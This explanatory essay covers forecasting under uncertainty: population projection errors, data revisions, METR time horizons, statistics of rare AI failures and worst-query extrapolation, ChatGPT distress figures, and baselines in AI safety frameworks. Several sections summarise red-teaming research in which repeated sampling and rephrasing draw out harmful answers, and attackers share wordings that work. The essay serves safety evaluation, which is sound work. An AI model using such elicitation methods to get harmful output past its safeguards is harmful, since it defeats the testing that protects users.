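Suppose a forecaster expects a programme to reach 82 million people in the target year, out of an expected population of 100 million. The central forecast is 82% coverage, which is above the target. But the forecast of 82 million has a standard deviation of 5%, so there is only about a two-in-three chance that the actual number will be within 5% of it.

Logarithms simplify the calculation, because they turn a ratio into a subtraction and a small percentage error into an almost equal difference:

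ln(coverage) = ln(number reached) − ln(population)

If the population is certain to be 100 million, all the error comes from the number reached. The central forecast is ln(0.82) − ln(0.80) = 0.0247 above the target. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the target lies 0.0247 / 0.05 = 0.49 standard deviations below the forecast. In a normal distribution, 69% of outcomes lie above such a point, so the programme has a 69% chance of meeting its target.

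In reality the population is uncertain as well. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has three parts:

variance of ln(coverage) = variance of ln(number reached) + variance of ln(population) − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two errors move together, and it is zero if they are independent. If the population forecast also has a 5% error, independent of the first, the variance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.071, and the chance of success falls to 64%.

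Suppose a new census puts the population at 104 million, again with a 5% error. The central forecast of coverage drops to 78.8% and the chance of success to 42%. Uncertainty about the population lowered the chance by only 5 percentage points, but raising the central population estimate by 4% lowered it by another 22. More uncertainty moves the chance towards 50%, so it raises a chance that is below 50%. If the population were certain to be 104 million, the programme would have only a 39% chance.

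The calculation so far assumes that the number of patients does not depend on the population. But if the clinics have room, a larger population will bring them more patients, and the two errors will tend to go in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125. Subtracting twice this from the sum of the two variances brings the standard deviation back to 5%. If the population is then expected to reach 104 million, the programme should reach about 2% more people than planned, or 83.6 million, and its chance of meeting the target is 54% instead of 42%.

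| Population forecast | Number reached | Central forecast of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 million | 82 million | 82.0% | 5.0% | 69% |
| 100 million, 5% error | 82 million, independent of population | 82.0% | 7.1% | 64% |
| 104 million, 5% error | 82 million, independent of population | 78.8% | 7.1% | 42% |
| 100 million, 5% error | 82 million, correlation 0.5 | 82.0% | 5.0% | 69% |
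| 104 million, 5% error | 83.6 million, correlation 0.5 | 80.4% | 5.0% | 54% |

The correlation can also be negative, for example if a war drives refugees into the country and closes some of its clinics. At a correlation of −0.5, the chance in the second row would be 61%.

### How wrong are population projections?

A standard deviation of 5% is realistic for the error in a large country's population projection 20 years ahead. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared old projections by the United Nations and the World Bank with later estimates. For countries of 100 million people or more, projections 20 years ahead were wrong by 4% on average. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average absolute error, or 5%.

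For countries with fewer than a million people, the average error was 19%, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 24%. An error that large in the population figure would make the chance in the second row 54%, however well the programme could predict its own patient numbers.

Projections for the whole world have been much more accurate. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was 3.6% above its 1998 estimate for that year. Errors for individual countries partly cancel out in the total, so the accuracy of world projections is a poor guide to a national target. Bulatao, summarising the council's work, puts the average error for countries at seven or eight times the error for the world in projections 5 to 15 years ahead.

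The size of the error also depends on the age group. UN projections for Europe and Northern America made 15 years ahead overestimated the number of children under five by 12% and underestimated the number of people over 80 by 12%. Errors for people of working age were much smaller. A forecaster should therefore allow for a larger baseline error for a child vaccination target than for an adult one.

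Much of the error in short projections comes from a wrong starting figure. The council calculated that errors in the starting population explained at least 60% of the bias in projections 5 years ahead, but only about 10% in projections 30 years ahead. For a target five years away, the date of the country's last census is therefore worth checking before its birth rate. Nigeria's 1991 census cut estimates of its population by almost 30%. A similar cut in the example would make the programme's 82 million patients 117% of the population, which is impossible, so the patient records would need checking too.

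A forecaster can use the ranges the UN now publishes for its population projections instead of working out the errors in past projections. The UN's latest methodology (United Nations, 2024) uses a probabilistic model for migration for the first time, as well as for births and deaths. These ranges may be somewhat too narrow. *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (Swanson, 2025) applied a different method to the world's population and found similar results but more uncertainty.

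### Energy projections and persistent bias

EIA made the petrol forecast on which the ethanol volumes were based. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports that EIA's projections of total energy use since 1994 differed from actual use by an average of 9.2%, and that 81% of them were too high. Its projections of petroleum use differed by an average of 10.5%, and 73% were too high.

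| Years after the first projected year | Standard deviation of error, total energy use | Standard deviation of error, petroleum use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 12.0% |

These standard deviations measure the spread of the errors around their average, so they leave out any bias the projections share. A forecaster who copied them without adjusting the central estimate would make the same mistake as the programme that expected 100 million people instead of 104 million.

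Some of the bias arises because EIA's main scenario assumes that laws will stay as they are, when new laws have usually made cars, buildings and appliances more efficient. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) gives this as one reason why energy use has stayed below successive projections. It also lists the pandemic, a shift towards industries that use less energy, and slow growth after the financial crisis.

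Correcting a projection by the average of its past errors can make it worse. An earlier edition of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* reported an average error below 3% for petroleum use and found that projections had more often been too low than too high. Raising later projections to allow for this would have made them less accurate. A correction is safer when the cause of the error is known and likely to continue, as with EIA's assumption about laws. Even then, a partial correction seems wiser than a full one, since new laws can also increase energy use.

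### Choosing a target from its probability

The same method can be used to find the target that has a given chance of being met. In the second row of the first table, a target of 82% would have a 50% chance, a target of 86% would have a 25% chance, and a target of about 90% would have a 10% chance. The managers can then decide how ambitious they want to be, knowing roughly how likely they are to meet each target.

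The Guttmacher Institute and the UN Population Division took this approach when they set their country targets for contraceptive coverage. They estimated that in 2030, compared with the current pace of progress, meeting the targets would add $480 million to the cost of contraceptive services and reduce the number of women with an unmet need for modern methods by 41 million. Estimating a probability for each country would have shown much earlier how unlikely Family Planning 2020 was to meet its worldwide goal.

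A low probability isn't always a reason to reject a target, because an ambitious target can attract money that makes it more likely to be met. But forecasters should count that money only if there is some evidence that it will arrive.

### Which edition of the data counts?

Even after the target year, whether a target was met can depend on which edition, or vintage, of the data people use. The National Research Council found that the UN changed its estimate of the world's population in 1950 seventeen times in its yearbooks between 1951 and 1996. Buettner (2020) compares the first estimate, 2.406 billion in the 1951 edition, with the latest available to him, 2.536 billion in the 2019 edition. The first was 5.1% lower. He estimates that between half and four fifths of the UN demographers' work on each edition goes into revising estimates for past years.

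The measured accuracy of an old forecast depends on which edition of the data it is checked against. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that no world population projection since 1968 had missed by more than 5%. The National Research Council had put the error of the 1968 forecast for 2000 at 7%. The two reviews compared the projections with estimates published more than 20 years apart, which may explain part of the difference.

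If an agency changes what it measures instead of revising old figures, the series has a break. Two statistics about AI show how a revision or a break can determine the answer to a forecasting question.

### The share of firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until October 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services", which excluded businesses that used AI only for tasks such as accounting or advertising. The share answering yes to that question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. In November, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and 17.3% said yes.

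If the old trend of about 0.27 percentage points a month had continued, real growth would explain only about half a point of that increase. The new question probably explains the rest. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) similarly attributes most of the disagreement between surveys of AI use to differences in how they measure it.

Suppose someone had asked in September 2025 whether the Bureau would report that at least 15% of firms used AI by the end of the year. The trend on the old question pointed to about 11%. Firms' own plans had also been a good guide. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and actual use had reached that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). A careful forecaster would have said 15% was very unlikely, but on the new question the share had already passed 17% in November.

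A forecaster can include the risk of such a change in the estimate:

chance of yes = chance of a break × chance of yes after a break + chance of no break × chance of yes without one

If there is a 20% chance that the question will be broadened, a 95% chance of reaching 15% on the broader question, and a 5% chance of reaching it on the old one, the total chance of meeting the target is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%. The possible change in wording accounts for 19 of those 23 percentage points.

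The new series also leaves open whether "AI adoption by business" means the share of firms that use AI or that share weighted by employment. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper published by the Bureau, gives 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, but 32% when it weights firms by employment. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the firms that use it employ nearly a third of workers.

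### A time horizon one minute below 12 hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. After testing a model on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h that chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

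On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized large values of β and made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). For the strongest models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their time horizons were too long. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

After the correction, the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR's first figure, published on 20 February, must have been between 12 and 15 hours, since the mistake inflated it by at most a quarter. No other model had a longer horizon in March. If forecasters had been asked whether METR would report a horizon of at least 12 hours by the end of that month, the answer would be yes according to the first figure and no according to the corrected one.

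A difference of one minute is not evidence of what the model can do. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Using only METR's private tasks would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A forecaster whose central estimate is close to the threshold is therefore mostly predicting METR's choice of method.

The series had already changed in January, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers the old and new versions of the series separately. Since May 2026, METR has also warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR does not promise to test every model, so a question about a particular model may never get an answer.

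### How to word the question

Whoever writes a forecasting question can prevent most of these disputes by fixing four things before anyone makes a forecast:

| What to fix | Firms that use AI, end of 2025 | Time horizon of at least 12 hours, end of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Census Bureau's two-weekly business survey | METR's page of time horizons |
| Definition | Share of firms that use AI "in producing goods or services", not weighted by employment | 50% horizon of any public model on the enlarged set of tasks |
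| Vintage | First figure published for the last survey period of the year | Figure on the page on 31 March |
| Revisions and breaks | Ignore later revisions; if the Bureau drops the question, use the last figure based on it | Accept corrections made by 31 March and ignore later ones; if METR changes the tasks, use the last figure based on the old ones |

With this wording, the answer to both questions is no. The first published figure gives a quick and final answer, but using it would have preserved METR's mistake. A later figure allows time for corrections, though without a cutoff date for revisions the answer could change indefinitely.

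The vintage of the population figure can affect the health programme's chance of success more than anything the clinics do. If the managers agree at the start to use today's projection of 100 million people, their 80% target becomes a count target of 80 million, much as India's ration shares became a fixed number of people. The programme then has a 69% chance of success, even if the next census finds 104 million. If they agree to use the latest census available in the target year, the target remains a share, and a higher census count could make them miss it.

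## What does a tested failure rate say once an AI system has many more users?

A company may test an AI system on thousands of queries before release, and users may then send it billions. If the failure rate stays the same, the number of failures grows in proportion to use, as it does with flights and reactors. With AI systems, the rate itself is often uncertain because the worst failures may be so rare that none occur in testing. The company then has to estimate how high the rate could be from a test that contained none of these failures.

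### What a clean test proves

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of queries, its chance of getting through *n* independent queries without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the "rule of three". After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, a billion uses would produce about a million failures.

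The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

Bland (2013) notes in *Detecting a single event* that the best estimate of the failure rate after a test with no failures is zero, which is different from the limit. He also uses a stricter limit, the failure rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of showing no failures. That limit is about 3.7 ÷ n, or 0.12% for 3,000 trials.

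Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for combining the test result with what people already know. This gives a more sensible forecast for a billion uses than either zero or the upper limit. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 3,000 trials without a failure would be 1 in 3,002, or about 333,000 failures in a billion uses. But hardly anyone thinks a carefully trained system is as likely to fail on 90% of queries as on 0.1%, so a good record from earlier versions should lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on how closely the new version resembles them.

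The rule can also be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it becomes more pessimistic when people combine several limits. If a company looks for ten kinds of failure in 3,000 trials and finds none, each kind has a limit of 0.1%, and adding them gives 1%. But the limit for all ten together is still 0.1%, because a higher total rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

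### How large the test must be

To keep the expected number of failures below *c* over *N* uses, the rate must be below c ÷ N. A clean test can show this only if its upper limit is low enough:

3 ÷ n ≤ c ÷ N, so n ≥ 3N ÷ c

| Uses | Expected failures allowed | Highest rate | Clean trials required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
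| 10 billion | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

To keep the same limit on expected failures, a company has to expand its test as fast as use grows. If it tests its system once and then gains ten times as many users, who each use it as often as earlier users did, the same test result is consistent with ten times as many failures. To keep the limit below three expected failures, the company must test the system more times than people will use it.

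A system that only just meets the requirement, with a failure rate of exactly c ÷ N, has only a 5% chance of getting through 3N ÷ c trials without a failure. At half that rate, the chance is 22%. For a 90% chance of passing, the rate must be nearly 30 times lower than c ÷ N. A company could plan a test that allows one failure, but one failure in n trials gives an upper limit of about 4.7 ÷ n on the failure rate, so the test must be almost 60% larger.

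Less testing is needed for a failure that would be tolerable once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. That averages one failure a day, although about 37% of days would have none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a company would need 3 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of queries.

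### Why 3,000 responses may not be 3,000 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials drawn from the same mix of queries that users will send. Asking 30 queries 100 times each gives 3,000 responses but samples only 30 queries. If one query in 1,000 reliably causes a failure, such a test has a 97% chance of including none of the queries that do.

Asking each query only once can also miss harmful answers, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, freely available models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced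 at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

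The count also depends on what the testers call a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful responses, the next adds responses in which the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest adds gibberish. It also notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures. Over a billion uses, the small difference between success rates of 99.9% and 99.99% is the difference between a million failures and 100,000.

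Researchers have found ways to estimate very low rates with fewer trials. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain repetition with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) directs more of the testing effort to half-written responses that seem likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion into a series of more common steps. For example, if 1 response in 100 reaches a first warning level, 1 in 100 of those reaches a second, and 1 in 100 of those is a failure, the failure rate is 1 in a million. Each step is common enough to measure with a few thousand responses.

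These methods reduce the cost of a test, but the testers still have to choose the right queries.

### Forecasting the worst query

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses, because some queries come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries.

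They start from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. From these probabilities they calculate, among other things:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour if the model answers each once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

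Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1% but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 63% and the other 999 have a probability of zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but a developer could remove it by fixing that one query.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with the probability but has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can never lead to a probability above 100%. They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

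ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption that the relationship is a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, roughly 1 query in 1,000 should exceed the highest score, 2 in 1,000 the second highest, and so on.

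Let Q(n) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. The share is then 1/n, and its logarithm is −ln n:

−ln n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

(The paper's own version of the second line has the wrong sign for *b*. Schwarzer and Niekum, whose work on the method comes up below, give it correctly.) Converting the score back into a probability gives:

−ln p = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since *a* is negative, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. If the probability *p* is written as 10^(−*k*), *k* shrinks by that factor too.

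Suppose the worst query has a probability of 10^(−6) in a set of 100 queries and 10^(−4) in a set of 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast divides it by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Exponent *k* | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
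| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 99% instead of 0.2%. A cruder forecast, in which the probability keeps rising a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in queries, would reach 100% at 100,000 queries and then exceed 100%, which is impossible.

In this example, the worst query in a test of 1,000 would produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, so the behaviour would almost certainly not appear in the test. But among a billion queries, at least one would probably produce it in nearly half of attempts.

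### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic models from 2024. They had another model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects where a model should refuse to give dangerous information. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst query in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000.

For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores in the test instead of only the ten highest. The shape of the curve then depends mostly on ordinary queries, which may have little to do with the worst ones.

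| Worst-query forecasts | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The fit to the ten highest scores came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. For both figures to be right, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to. The average error was 0.68 powers of ten smaller with tests of 1,000 queries than with tests of 100.

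Forecasts that are too high may delay a release unnecessarily, but those that are too low give false reassurance. So a method that underestimates a third of the time would be better than one that underestimates nearly three quarters of the time, even if its error were not also smaller.

In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues gave a model various sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable and one undesirable action. The forecasts of the highest probability of an undesirable choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended conversations.

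To save computing time, the main experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, so they missed responses that gave the same information in different words. A smaller experiment with 10,000 queries sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword. In some cases, no query in the test produced the behaviour more than half the time, but at least one query in the larger set did. The method correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

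The largest query sets were about 1,000 times the size of the smallest tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That expectation seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as they tested, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with each step.

They also assumed that people send the same mix of queries before and after release, and that attackers do not change their methods in response to the model. But attackers do adapt: someone who finds a wording that works can share it, and a query that was one in a billion last week may then arrive thousands of times a day.

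### Queries that the test never contained

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors in these forecasts come from. Chance variation among the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' results, where about two thirds of forecasts were too high. If the true curve bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If a rare and dangerous kind of query is missing from the test, the forecast will be too low.

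They illustrate the last problem with a model that complies with a forbidden request in one query out of 100 million. A test of a million queries would have a 1% chance of including such a query, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. By the rule of three, a test needs about 300 million queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If results on common queries give no information about this rare kind, no method of extrapolation can estimate its frequency from a test that doesn't include it.

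The problem occurs with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of chatbot conversations and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models of very different sizes, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only about eight times as large.

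Jones and colleagues got better results with much longer extrapolations. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all their queries on a subject from the same instructions, so the queries resembled one another more than real users' queries do. If so, such forecasts would probably be too low more often after a release than the 34% Jones and colleagues found.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its failures become easier to predict. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold, so the typical error shrank about eightfold, and it also made the model far less likely to reveal the password. But when they left out a safeguard against making the model riskier, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. This is a clear case of Goodhart's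 law, because the model became easier to predict partly by becoming worse.

Fitting a more flexible curve may not help either. The straight-line method assumes a particular shape for the tail, the part of the distribution with the highest scores. Statisticians can estimate the shape from the data instead, but *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates easily produce false positives. It recommends checking, among other things, whether the result holds when the cutoff for high scores changes.

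A developer should therefore spend part of its testing budget on finding new kinds of query, for example through a small trial release, rather than spending it all on more queries of the kinds it already has.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

When a system has hundreds of millions of users, even a very small percentage of them is a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Some users are in both groups, so adding the two percentages would count them twice.

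ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the larger group had 1.2 million people and the smaller had 560,000. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026. The table shows what happens if the shares stay the same.

| Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
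|---|---|---|
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| 1.2 billion (hypothetical) | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

If ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion users, the first share would have to fall from 0.15% to 0.10% to keep the number of people at 1.2 million.

These people show signs of distress, but the count doesn't show whether ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI points out that distress occurs in every human society, so some of it will appear in any service with so many users. If people who were already unwell start to use ChatGPT, the count rises even though nobody's health has changed. To estimate how much harm the system causes, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, notes that it is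 hard to establish a causal link between distress and turning to a chatbot for help. He also mentions anecdotal reports of delusions in users with no earlier mental health condition, so the lack of a clear causal estimate doesn't show that the harm is zero.

The percentages are uncertain. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of users, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.07% flagged for signs of psychosis or mania. A detector can also miss people, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI warned that later measurements may not be comparable with these, because it keeps changing its definitions and methods. A future fall from 0.15% to 0.10% might therefore come from a new detector.

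### What if the system improves?

A growing number of users in distress need not mean a growing number of bad responses, because the system may get better at responding. The two depend on different rates:

bad responses = users × share in distress × sensitive responses per such user × share of those responses that are bad

OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced the rate of bad responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the number of users then grew by half and nothing else changed, the number of bad responses would be 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525 times what it had been, a fall of nearly half. The number of users would have to nearly triple to cancel the improvement.

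OpenAI measured this reduction itself, using its own definition of a desirable response. Outside clinicians compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, depending on the subject. These figures are not directly comparable with the 65%, because the older model and the conversations were different. Even a 39% reduction would slightly outweigh growth of 50%, since 0.61 × 1.5 is about 0.92. But the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their ratings, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

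The improvement seems to have continued. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That would reduce failures from 14% to about 1%. But the simulated conversations may differ from real ones, and the percentages cannot be multiplied by the number of users in distress to count bad responses. In 2025, OpenAI made the same point about its tests, which it had deliberately filled with hard cases.

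Improving a model also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the new version could have failures that the old one lacked. If the old version went 3 million trials without a failure, those trials may still be useful as background knowledge, but they don't count as 3 million trials of the new version. A company that updates its model every few months therefore has to repeat much of its testing, even if each version is better than the last.

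### What if the new users are different?

Later users may also differ from the first ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that use of ChatGPT's consumer versions spread beyond early adopters in the first quarter of that year, growing across age groups, among people with typically feminine names, and in more countries.

If 400 million new users joined the original 800 million, the overall share would depend on both groups:

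overall share = (800 million × 0.15% + 400 million × share among new users) ÷ 1.2 billion

| Share among new users | Overall share | People with signs of suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.12% | 1.4 million |
| 0.15% | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| 0.30% | 0.20% | 2.4 million |

The published figures do not show which row is closest to the truth. New users might be people who turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist, or people who use it only to write emails. In either case, the overall share could change even if the original users were no better or worse than before.

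The system's failure rate can shift for the same reason. A model that responds well to distress in English may do worse in a language with less training data, and the original test may have missed that language because too few users wrote in it. OpenAI could separate these effects by publishing estimates for new users, long-standing users and major languages alongside the overall figures.

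## What are AI capability thresholds compared with, and does the comparison hold still?

AI developers set capability thresholds for what a system enables people to do, such as make a biological weapon. A model crosses such a threshold only if people can do much more with it than without it, so the developer has to decide what "without it" means. It might mean the tools people had in 2021, or everything they can use today, including last year's AI models.

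A capability threshold can compare a model with the fixed set of tools from a named year (a dated comparison) or with whatever tools are available at the time of the test (a moving comparison). In a moving comparison, each new model has to beat better tools than the last one did.

AI developers publish capability thresholds in safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have such a framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

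### Five releases and a threshold of 10 points

Suppose 20% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task with ordinary tools. A developer promises to add safeguards to any model that raises that share by 10 percentage points or more. It then releases five models, each adding 4 points.

| Release | Beginners who succeed | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the original 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
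| 1 | 24% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 28% | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 32% | 4 | **12** |
| 4 | 36% | 4 | **16** |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | **20** |

If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, no release crosses the threshold, although the five together double the success rate. Comparing each model with the one two releases earlier would give the same result, since the gain would never exceed 8 points. If the developer compares each model with the original 20%, the third release crosses the threshold.

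The moving comparison also depends on how often the developer releases models. If the developer had made the same progress in two releases of 10 points each, both would have crossed the threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a rule that prevents small gains from adding up without triggering a new assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. To decide whether a later version needs another full assessment, it compares that version with the last one it fully assessed, not the last one it released. In the example, the first release would get a full assessment at 24%. If a gain of 10 points triggered another, the fourth release would get it, because at 36% it is 12 points above the first. Google would then compare the fifth release with the fourth.

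### What the frameworks compare

The table lists thresholds from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google's April 2026 framework and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Threshold | Comparison | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI: speeding up its own AI research | What its researchers achieved in 2024 | No |
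| Anthropic: helping expert teams develop new biological or chemical weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | No |
| Anthropic: automating AI research | The pace expected without AI's help, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | The expected pace moves |
| Google: helping people misuse AI for severe harm | "a baseline without generative AI" | Only the part that isn't AI |
| Google: speeding up AI development | "historical rates" | Google names no period |

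OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Its 2024 baseline for AI research is less strict, because its researchers already had chatbots by then. Any help those chatbots gave is part of the baseline, so it doesn't count towards the threshold.

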